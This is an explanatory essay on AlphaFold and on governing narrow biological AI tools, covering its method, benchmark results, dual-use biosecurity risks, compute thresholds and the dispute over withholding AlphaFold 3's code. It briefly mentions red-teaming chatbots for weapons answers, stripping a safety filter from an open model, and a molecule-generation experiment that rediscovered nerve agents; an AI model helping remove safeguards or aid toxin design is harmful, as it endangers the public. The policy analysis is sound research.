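# Governing narrow scientific AI systems: AlphaFold and the questions of access, dual use and oversight

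## What is AlphaFold, and what counts as a narrow scientific AI system?

AlphaFold is a family of artificial intelligence systems that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, the molecules that do most of the chemical work in living cells. DeepMind, the London laboratory now called Google DeepMind, entered the first version in a scientific contest in 2018 and a far more accurate second version in 2020. A third version, built with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, followed in 2024. AlphaFold 2 can predict in minutes a structure that can take a laboratory months or years to determine. Two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

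AlphaFold is also the best-known narrow scientific AI system, meaning a model trained on data from one scientific domain to do one task or a family of related tasks in that domain. It cannot write a letter or explain in words what a protein it has modelled does. Lawmakers and AI companies wrote most of today's AI rules with general-purpose models in mind, which are usually trained on human language and can do a wide range of unrelated tasks. Whether those rules suit a system like AlphaFold, and what should replace them if they do not, depends a good deal on what such a system does.

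### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. A chain can have a few dozen amino acids or several thousand. It folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. For example, an enzyme has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and an antibody has a surface that grips part of a virus. A chemist designing a drug to block a protein would first like to know the shape of its pocket.

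Biologists can easily obtain the order of a protein's amino acids, called its sequence, by reading it off the gene. Determining the protein's shape is hard, and a single structure can take months or years of work. Experimenters may grow a crystal of the protein and measure how it scatters X-rays. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024), the scientific background to the Nobel Prize, puts the archive at about 200,000 structures, against more than 200 million protein sequences identified in living things. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of effort, experiments covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, which had received more attention than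 most.

Researchers had reason to hope that a computer could close the gap. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972, had found that an unfolded protein returns to the same shape, so its sequence must contain most of the information needed to determine that shape. Structure prediction is the attempt to compute a molecule's shape from its components. Trying every possible shape is impractical because a chain of 100 amino acids could take roughly 10^47 of them, according to an estimate that goes back to the biologist Cyrus Levinthal.

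### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 avoids that search by using records of evolution and of past experiments. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the full method.

The user supplies a protein's sequence. The software searches large databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. Biologists have known since the 1990s that if two positions tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a close relative, the software can use that structure too.

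A neural network then processes the alignment together with a second table, whose entries describe how the two positions in each pair sit relative to each other. Its 48 successive blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, use each table to update the other. The network also uses third positions to revise the entry for each pair, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

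The next stage builds the shape by starting with all the amino acids at a single point, then shifting and turning each one separately, as if they weren't joined in a chain, until a structure forms. The output goes back through the network several times for refinement. The user receives coordinates for every atom except hydrogen and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. For a chain of 384 amino acids, the network needs about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the database search.

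DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. The network predicted the shape of a stretch of protein, and the software measured how far the predicted atoms lay from the experimental ones and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the error. Jumper and colleagues added two training methods that needed no new experiments. They hid parts of the alignments and had the network fill them in. They also ran an early version on about 350,000 sequences, most without a known structure. Adding its more confident predictions to the final version's training data improved accuracy considerably.

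Because AlphaFold depends on past data, its accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 relatives in the databases. It is also much weaker on proteins whose shape comes mainly from contact with other, different proteins.

### The 2020 result

AlphaFold became famous for its results in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants protein sequences whose structures nobody has yet published, and assessors compare each prediction with the experimental structure without knowing who made the prediction.

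The main score is the global distance test. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the 2020 assessment team, gives a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 means the prediction is largely random. Around 50, the overall fold is right; above 80, the details are increasingly correct; and above 95, the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

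On the hardest targets, the best average scores stayed below 40 through the 2016 contest, then rose to about 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold took part. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 across all its targets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats a score of about 90 as on par with experiment, since experimental structures contain errors too. By the rough guide of Lupas and colleagues, the median falls just short of that standard, though they also place it in the experimental range. AlphaFold 2 was clearly more accurate than its competitors, with a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide.

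The assessors were suspicious at first. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a receptor from a microbe, but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure from them. Nobody could have looked up the structure, because it was still unknown. The laboratory solved it easily once it used the AlphaFold 2 prediction as a starting point.

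Contest targets are few, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on thousands of structures the archive released after the training cut-off. For proteins without a close relative in the training data, the median error over the whole chain was 1.46 ångström. This is somewhat worse than the contest figure, partly because the contest measured sections of a protein separately, while the whole-chain error also includes mistakes in how the sections pack together.

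### The database and the Nobel Prize

DeepMind published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted structures. The database began in 2021 with proteins from humans and other well-studied organisms, and by 2022 it held more than 200 million structures. By 2025, its website had drawn over 4.5 million users (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*).

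Only about 35% of the 200 million predictions in the AlphaFold Database met the criteria for high confidence, according to the review *Application of artificial intelligence large language models in drug target discovery*. In *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found that the database's structures were based on sequences from April 2021, and that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with the sequence records of June 2025. Bertoni and colleagues describe a November 2025 release that brought the database back into line with the sequence records.

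David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for protein structure prediction. By then, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, according to the Academy's press release, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024).

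### What AlphaFold 3 added

Proteins usually work by binding to other molecules, including DNA, RNA (the working copy of a gene) and small molecules, which include most drugs. AlphaFold 2 modelled only protein chains. AlphaFold 3, whose release terms set off a separate dispute, predicts how a complex of these different molecules fits together. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the final stage of the network with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the network learns to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

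The team tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, counting a prediction as correct if the small molecule lay within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed Vina, a standard program for this task, even though only Vina had information from the solved structure.

The new method has its own faults. A diffusion model can invent plausible structure in regions that have no fixed shape, although AlphaFold 3 usually gives such regions very low confidence. In 4.4% of cases on the same test, the output contained a molecule with the wrong handedness, a mirror-image error that can matter a great deal in a drug. AlphaFold 3 also predicted a closed shape for the protein cereblon both with and without a drug bound, although cereblon is open when empty.

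### In what sense it is superhuman

AlphaFold has to be compared with laboratory experiments or with other software, and how well it does depends on which is used. People often call it superhuman, but unlike in chess, there is no human score to beat, because no one predicts protein structures by hand.

AlphaFold 2 clearly outperformed other software in 2020. It is about as accurate as experiment in many cases and enormously faster, and for a few small proteins it may be more accurate. The paper *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* examines three contest targets that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures signals from atoms in solution. For two of them, the prediction fitted the laboratory's raw data as well as or better than the laboratory's own structure did. The laboratory's structure fitted better for the third,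 a protein that moves a great deal. Three proteins are too few to generalise from, but the exception is the kind one would expect. On a small set of RNA molecules, AlphaFold 3 did not match a team of specialists who guided their software by hand.

The larger claim is that AlphaFold changed how biology works. In *Starting at Go*, a commentary on an earlier prize for the same work, Rothman (2023) calls AlphaFold a revolutionary advance because it made accurate structure prediction practical for the vast majority of proteins. Biologists used to get a structure at the end of a long project, if at all. Now they can begin with a predicted one and use experiments to test or refine it, as Lupas's laboratory did with its receptor. AlphaFold did not replace experimental work, and it could not have been trained without the structures that experimenters had deposited over half a century.

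Lupas and colleagues regard the basic problem of predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence as solved for most proteins that fold. They dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution should also bring understanding. They also list four questions outside AlphaFold 2's scope: how a protein folds, how it moves and adjusts to conditions, what it binds, and what it then does. AlphaFold 3 has since addressed part of the binding question. Neither version can predict much about movement, because both learned from an archive of static structures. A predicted shape is therefore a strong hypothesis that a drug developer still has to test in the laboratory.

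### Prediction and design

Baker received his half of the Nobel Prize for protein design, the reverse of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Designers choose a shape and look for a sequence that would fold into it. In 2003 Baker's group produced Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature, and X-ray measurements confirmed the computed structure.

A design tool proposes new molecules or sequences, whereas a prediction tool adds knowledge about a molecule its user already has in mind. The difference matters for governance because a design can be a recipe for a molecule that has never existed. Protein designers also run their candidates through AlphaFold to see which are likely to fold as intended, so a predictor can be one step in a design process without proposing anything itself.

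### From narrow to general

"Narrow" and "general-purpose" are the two ends of a scale. The systems below run roughly from the narrow end to the general one.

| System | Trained on | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind | Decades of reconstructed past weather | The state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago | A forecast, in six-hour steps |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures and sequences | A protein sequence | A shape, with confidence scores |
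| AlphaFold 3 | Structures of proteins and other molecules | The components of a complex | The shape of the complex |
| ESM3, a protein model | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Any partial description of a protein | The missing parts, including new proteins |
| Evo 2, a genome model | DNA from across the living world | A stretch of DNA | A measure of how likely the stretch is, or new DNA |
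| A chatbot | Text on almost every subject, often images too | A request in ordinary language | Text, computer code, advice |

Systems that fall between the narrow and general extremes are hard to classify. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes part of a protein's sequence, part of its structure, or keywords for its function, and fills in the rest. It can therefore predict a structure, suggest what a protein does, or design a new one. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute in California and its partners, covers more of biology because DNA encodes proteins, RNA and the switches that control genes. Neither model can do general tasks outside biology, such as drafting a contract.

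*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 should count as general because it handles many different protein tasks with little retraining. Whether breadth within one science amounts to generality in law is disputed. In ordinary terms, ESM3 and Evo 2 are broad but limited to biology, and both fall within the definition of a narrow scientific system given above, though near its edge. All the systems in the table that were trained on biological data, from AlphaFold 2 to Evo 2, are biological AI tools.

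The scale measures the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them or how dangerous it is. A model with one task can be harmless or hazardous, depending on the task.

### What a model consists of, and how people get to use it

Arguments about access are usually about which parts of a model its owner releases. The code is the instructions for building and running the network. The training data is what the network learned from, and for AlphaFold 2 it was almost entirely public. The model weights are the numbers set during training, which encode what the network learned. Anyone with the code and the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines without supervision.

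An owner who wants to keep control can offer API access instead. The model stays on the owner's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the owner can monitor and limit their use. The smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion weights, is free to download for research, while the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion are available only through the developer's API, which filters requests for safety.

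Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change or add abilities. It takes far less work than training a new model from scratch. DeepMind fine-tuned AlphaFold 2 after the 2020 contest to add a second kind of confidence estimate. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can also fine-tune it for purposes the developer never chose.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Many rules use it as a threshold because it is easier to measure than ability. AlphaFold 2 used little training compute compared with chatbots. One training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which is fewer than 10^22 operations even if the chips ran at full speed throughout.

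Published figures for training computation can be misleading. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3, trained on 771 billion tokens (units of data). A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model of that size, it gives about 6.5 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of the reported figure. The larger number probably belongs to the version with 98 billion weights. That would put the freely downloadable ESM3 well below the 10^23 threshold that the paper says it exceeds.

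## How does governing a narrow scientific system differ from governing a general-purpose model?

Most proposals for governing advanced AI assume that a few rich companies build the models that matter. A regulator could then talk to all of them, ask them to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, and use training compute to decide which models to look at first. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 essay by John Halstead for the research organisation GovAI, argues that this approach suits biological AI tools badly because many groups around the world can afford to build them, testing them can create dangerous knowledge, biologists expect one another to publish their models, and training compute is a poor sign of how risky a tool is.

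Some of these differences have shrunk since 2024, because companies have invested heavily in biological AI and chatbots have changed.

### The floor and the ceiling

Halstead's argument starts from the idea that chatbots and biological AI tools would help different people do different kinds of harm. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Jonas Sandbrink, 2023) set out this idea by comparing language models with design tools.

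A chatbot may reduce the skill a person needs to cause harm that experts could already cause. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. One suggested reason is that its lead scientist, although a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, a distinction that a chatbot can explain in a few sentences.

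A design tool may increase the worst harm that the most skilled people could cause. Some biologists think evolution forces a trade-off on natural pathogens, so that the ones that spread most easily are seldom the deadliest. Sandbrink fears that a designer could make a pathogen that both spreads easily and is unusually deadly. He also thinks better design could make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops, and a more predictable weapon would weaken that objection.

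The distinction matters for policy because the safeguards differ. To prevent misuse by beginners, a company can train its chatbot to refuse certain questions and watch for suspicious accounts. Those measures do much less against experts. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) expect misuse of design tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, or from inside existing research facilities. Such people have the same training and equipment as the tool's legitimate users, and may ask it for much the same things.

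Nobody has measured either effect well. In 2023, Sandbrink described the risks as largely speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a Washington roundtable in June 2025, where more than 50 experts discussed these risks. It makes the same division, using the terms "diffusion" and "amplification", and still describes many of the most serious pathways as speculative. Participants pointed out that uplift is hard to estimate because laboratory work depends on skills people rarely write down and experiments vary from place to place.

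The division between language models and design tools isn't clean either. Sandbrink noted that design tools could also reduce the skill needed for misuse if their designs began to work without laboratory testing, and that language models might one day design better than specialised tools.

### Where AlphaFold fits

AlphaFold fits this scheme badly because it predicts protein structures but doesn't propose new proteins. Sandbrink defines design tools as systems trained on biological data that "can help design new proteins or other biological agents", and does not include AlphaFold among his examples. Moulange and colleagues use the same definition but list AlphaFold 2 as their first example. They differ over what counts as "help". Protein designers use AlphaFold to check their candidates, and Moulange and colleagues argue that accurate prediction reduces the laboratory time, money and expertise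 needed to develop a biological agent, whether a vaccine or a pathogen.

On that view AlphaFold is nearer the ceiling than the floor, because it speeds up expert work and does little for beginners. Halstead thought novices unlikely to succeed with biological AI tools because they lack both programming skills and scientific knowledge. The AlphaFold Database lets anyone look up a structure without programming, but a person who doesn't know what to do with a protein's shape gains little from seeing it.

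AlphaFold's method also has a use in defence. A design tool might disguise a toxin by giving it an unfamiliar sequence that folds into the same shape. Sandbrink therefore wants companies that make custom DNA to predict the structures of the proteins their customers' orders encode, and compare them with the structures of known harmful agents. Rules that restricted every structure predictor as if it were a design tool could hinder this screening.

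Exempting all predictors would be a mistake too. Some biological AI tools predict whether a changed virus would escape the immune system, and Sandbrink lists them separately as having dual-use implications. They don't design anything, but their predictions are much more directly relevant to weapons than the shape of a typical protein is. Rules should therefore depend first on what a tool predicts, and then on whether it designs anything.

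### Tests that could create new dangers

AI companies look for dangerous abilities in chatbots by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to get unacceptable answers. A tester might ask how to make a weapon and have an expert judge the reply. If the reply is correct, the company has learned something about its chatbot, but the expert already knew the answer.

Someone testing a design tool may receive a design for a dangerous virus that no one had thought of before. Finding out whether it works could mean making the virus and studying it, which Halstead considers too costly and too dangerous. He proposed that governments instead survey the published literature for signs of dangerous abilities in tools already released. This is much safer, but it can only find these signs after a tool is released, and the government can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

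The problem remains in 2026, but developers can still run safer checks on a model's outputs. The makers of the DNA model Evo 2 reported evaluations of its risks before they released it. The problem hardly arises for AlphaFold, because the CASP contest uses structures that experimenters have determined anyway, so the test reveals nothing dangerous. Testers would run into Halstead's problem only if they tried to measure how much AlphaFold helps someone choose among harmful designs.

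General-purpose models may come to pose the same difficulty. Halstead's contrast assumes that a chatbot can only repeat what experts know. If a chatbot can do original biology, its testers will also have to worry about what they might find.

### Many developers, some of them now rich

Biological AI tools are cheap by AI industry standards. Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a widely used structure predictor, at about $10,000, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When the White House asked AI companies for voluntary safety commitments in 2023, it began with seven companies. A similar promise covering biological AI tools would need hundreds of university groups in many countries to agree, and any group that refused could publish a tool for everyone else to use. If a government made the commitments compulsory, developers might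 move abroad.

The best check on whether this still holds comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Universities produced the vast majority of them, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI judged notable. The notable group includes general-purpose language models, nearly all of which come from companies, so the shift towards industry among biological AI tools alone must be smaller than these figures suggest.

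Companies built both AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, so regulators can deal with them much as they deal with the makers of chatbots. But not all advanced tools come from such companies. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, finds that the developers of 57 leading tools are spread across 24 countries.

Rising costs could have concentrated the field in the few organisations able to pay them. When Halstead wrote, the compute used for the largest biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. He calculated that at this pace the hardware cost of training one would reach about $400 million in 2026 and $2.7 billion in 2027, though he expected growth to slow before then. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that growth had already slowed, with rough estimates of 3.7 times a year for protein language models, which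 learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and 2.2 times for specialised models such as AlphaFold. The largest training runs in biology still use about a hundredth of the compute of the largest general-purpose ones.

Some small developers also build on large developers' models. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model, and 58 of those are based on Meta's ESM-2 family. Because much later work builds on a few base models, a regulator has an advantage that Halstead's picture of scattered laboratories leaves out. The time to use it is before a base model is released, and ESM-2 has already been public for years.

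### Open science

Most builders of biological AI tools come from a scientific tradition of publishing methods so that others can check and extend them. Halstead wrote that users could download and modify the vast majority of leading tools. Users can therefore easily remove any safeguard in such a tool. Moulange and colleagues give the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter a user could switch off by deleting one line of code.

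The figures in Epoch AI's catalogue are more mixed. About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, but only 23% with their weights. Both accounts may be right, because Halstead was describing the leading tools and the catalogue includes hundreds of obscure ones. Withholding these models' weights protects less than withholding a chatbot's, because another laboratory can train its own copy if the code and data are public and training costs a few thousand dollars.

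The more expensive models have become less open. Some versions of ESM3, for example, are available only through an API, though this is true of only 3.8% of the catalogue's models. Among leading language models, 95% have at least one documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

Open-science norms have never applied to the models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use, and Epoch AI says it has limited insight into them. Keeping a model inside a company stops outsiders from misusing it, but also from examining it.

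### Why compute is a poor guide to risk

Regulators can use training compute to rank language models roughly by ability because the leading models are similar. Their developers use similar networks and text, and train them all to predict the next word. More compute makes a model better at this prediction, and because text covers nearly every subject, the model improves at many things at once.

Biological AI tools have no such common task. Both models below work on proteins, but one is small and specialised and the other is large and general.

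| | RoseTTAFold | xTrimoPGLM-100B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicts a protein's shape | Can be adapted to many protein tasks, including generating new sequences |
| Number of weights | 130 million | 100 billion |
| Training hardware | 8 graphics processors for four weeks | 768 more advanced processors for just over five months |
| Training compute | About 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP |
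| Approximate cost | $10,000 to rent the processors | $1 million as a share of the hardware's price |

The figures for RoseTTAFold come from Moulange and colleagues. Those for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research, come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, except the cost, which comes from Halstead. xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 1,600 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, but that ratio is a poor guide to which model would be more useful for a particular task, legitimate or not.

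The large model isn't the best in its own family at every task. One common use of protein language models is to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's estimated probability of the mutated sequence and that of the original. A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, while a strongly negative one suggests damage. The task is clearly dual-use. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how fit viral variants would be and whether they would escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines.

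*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3-billion-weight version of xTrimoPGLM predicts protein fitness better than the 10-billion and 100-billion versions. In the ESM-2 family, a model with 650 million weights does better than one with 15 billion.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to larger models assigning too high a probability to the natural sequence. A model that gave the original amino acid a probability of one at every position would score every mutation as disastrous, while a model that gave all 20 amino acids the same probability would score every mutation as zero. Neither could distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones. They found that predictions were best when the model typically gave the original amino acids a probability of about 0.3. For example, for PTEN, a human protein that is often mutated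 in cancer, scores from an ESM-2 model with 150 million weights had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model in the family, with 8 million weights, and the largest.

Scale does help with other tasks. Hou and colleagues accept that larger protein language models are better at modelling structure, and Epoch AI notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperforms the largest ESM-2 on most benchmarks. More data can help too. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* tested models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024 and found that predictions of protein function improved overall, though not every year. Compute is therefore some guide to a model's ability in biology, but how good a guide depends on the task, and sometimes more compute goes with lower ability.

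Compute doesn't measure how dangerous a tool is, because the danger depends on what the tool predicts or designs. Halstead warned that a model trained with little compute and little data could still significantly improve someone's ability to do one narrow task. Data may be scarcer than compute, since predicting rare protein functions takes examples that specialists have labelled by hand. Epoch AI likewise thinks that the availability and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Developers can also adapt a finished model cheaply. Google DeepMind turned AlphaFold 2 into AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid will disrupt a human protein.

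Developers can also get around the definitions in a legal threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that if a rule defines a biological model by its share of biological training data, a developer can avoid the rule by changing the data mixture.

Since Halstead wrote, however, compute has become a worse guide to language models too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) already called it a "very imperfect proxy" for their risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that training compute no longer determines even the ability of the most advanced models, because developers can get better results by using more compute when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try many answers.

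A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter for language models, because the most capable ones all take a lot of compute to train. In biology, it may miss the tools that matter most. RoseTTAFold used about 1/270 of the 10^23 operations at which a 2023 US order required developers of biological models to report. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous tool of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

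### Is a narrow system safer?

In some ways, narrow systems are easier to govern than general-purpose models. AlphaFold has no open-ended goals and no means of acting on them, so nobody needs to ask whether it might deceive its developers or escape their control. Its performance is also easier to measure, because CASP can score how well it predicts structures, whereas no single test could do the same for a chatbot that gives advice on everything. And most of its users are scientists, who are easier to identify and set rules for than the general public.

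The point about goals is the strongest of these, and it holds for every narrow system that a person operates directly, including weather models such as GraphCast. The point about users is weaker, because AlphaFold 2 has had millions of users and a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot know who runs it.

None of this prevents misuse. What a person can do with a narrow system depends far more on its subject than on its breadth. A weather model and a model that designs toxic molecules may be equally narrow, but only the second would be much help to someone who wanted to poison people. Moulange and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that combined a system for generating molecules with another that predicts toxicity. Both were far narrower than a chatbot, but together they rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that the predictor rated as equally toxic.

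That experiment also shows how a measurable task can make misuse easier. A drug company wants an accurate toxicity score so that it can avoid poisons, but the same score can guide a search for them, and improving its accuracy helps with both.

Zakaria warns against the related assumption that specialised tools are safe because they are difficult to use. Difficulty keeps out beginners, but the ceiling argument is about experts.

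Narrowness is therefore a good reason to drop rules meant for systems that might act on their own, but not rules against misuse. To assess the risk of misuse, a regulator has to look at a system's subject and task. Most narrow systems would easily pass such a review. GraphCast raises few concerns about misuse, and Halstead himself thinks that most biological AI tools pose limited risks. But judging each tool by its task takes scientific expertise, so it is harder than checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The advantage of a system having no goals also depends on who or what is using it, because a general-purpose model can operate AlphaFold in pursuit of a goal.

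## Who decides who may use AlphaFold and its successors?

So far, the developers, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, have set the terms for each version of AlphaFold and for its successor, and no regulator had to approve those terms. In 2021 DeepMind published almost everything a user could want. The two companies later gave way in part to scientists who had protested, but in 2026 Isomorphic published almost nothing.

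| System and date | Code | Weights | Use by outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Public | Public | Allowed, though for the weights only from 2022 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Withheld | Withheld, with a limited web server instead | Not allowed |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Public | On request, for non-commercial organisations | Not allowed with Google's weights |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Only through deals with Isomorphic |

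### What the open release made possible

DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code on 15 July 2021 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a copy of the repository at the Institut Pasteur (2021). The licence lets anyone run, change and sell the software. DeepMind also published the weights, at first for non-commercial use only, but dropped that condition in early 2022. A drug company could then run AlphaFold 2 on its own computers without asking permission or revealing which proteins interested it.

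Outside researchers soon built things that DeepMind had not supplied. They set up servers that were easier to use, found ways to make predictions in bulk, and adapted the method to particular types of protein. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia listed these examples when he reviewed the AlphaFold 3 manuscript, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues wrote OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that anyone could retrain, and used it to test how the system handles shapes missing from its training data. Many proteins contain coiled stretches called alpha helices and flatter ones called beta sheets. A model trained only on helices could still predict the rough geometry of sheets. The experiment required retraining the network on chosen data, which nobody could do through a web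 server.

### A paper without code

When Abramson and colleagues published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, researchers could not download the model. They could use a free web server for non-commercial work. It accepted ten requests a day, which DeepMind later raised to 20, and offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not enter a newly designed one. Isomorphic had no such limits. Google said in its launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*, that Isomorphic was already using the model on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

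The paper came with pseudocode instead of the code. Pseudocode describes the algorithms step by step, but a programmer still has to turn it into working software.

Ten scientists wrote to *Nature*'s editors to object. One of them, Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and asked for the code several times without getting it. According to GEN, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

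*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, the letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, is mainly about reproducibility, the principle that other scientists should be able to check a published result. A central claim of the AlphaFold 3 paper was that the model can predict how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Readers could not test this on new molecules because the server did not accept them, and ten predictions a day were too few to test the other claims properly. Turning the pseudocode into software would take months. Even then, a group whose version performed worse might not know whether it had made a mistake or the paper's claims were too strong, because it could not run the original on the same cases.

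Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a scientific journal without meeting the journal's standards. They wrote that the amount AlphaFold 3's makers had disclosed was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website".

Not everyone agreed that the limits were so severe. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* calculated that a dozen students with accounts could together run about 7,000 free predictions a month. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the number of predictions, at least once the limit was 20 a day, but it doesn't address the molecules that the server refused.

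More than 500 people had signed the letter when AlphaFold 3's makers announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. By the end of May, the letter had more than 1,000 signatures. The timing suggests that the letter contributed to the decision, though the companies did not say so.

Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, defended the decision by telling Retraction Watch that the journal's policy allows exceptions to code sharing. She said editors weigh factors including biosecurity and ethics before allowing an exception. When they allow one, they ask the authors for a substitute, such as pseudocode. *Nature*'s editorial of 22 May, *AlphaFold3* (2024), also defended the decision. It argued that most of the world's research is privately funded and much of it never reaches a journal, so journals should work with companies to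 get more of it peer reviewed.

AlQuraishi replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their code. He feared that the field would become less open. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

The editorial's argument is better than its critics allowed. A company can always choose not to publish, and the pseudocode proved valuable. But peer review is weaker when reviewers cannot run the software, and *Nature* gave up its best chance to insist on the code's release. DeepMind wanted the publication, so before accepting the paper the editors could have asked for a dated promise to release the code. Instead, DeepMind made the promise under public pressure, in a non-binding social media post.

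### Was the reason commerce or biosecurity?

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding the code, though Skipper's answer could leave the impression that it did so because the code was dangerous. In *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, Johnson (2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, who told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance scientists' access against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the open letter, looked for a statement from DeepMind giving biosecurity as its reason and found none.

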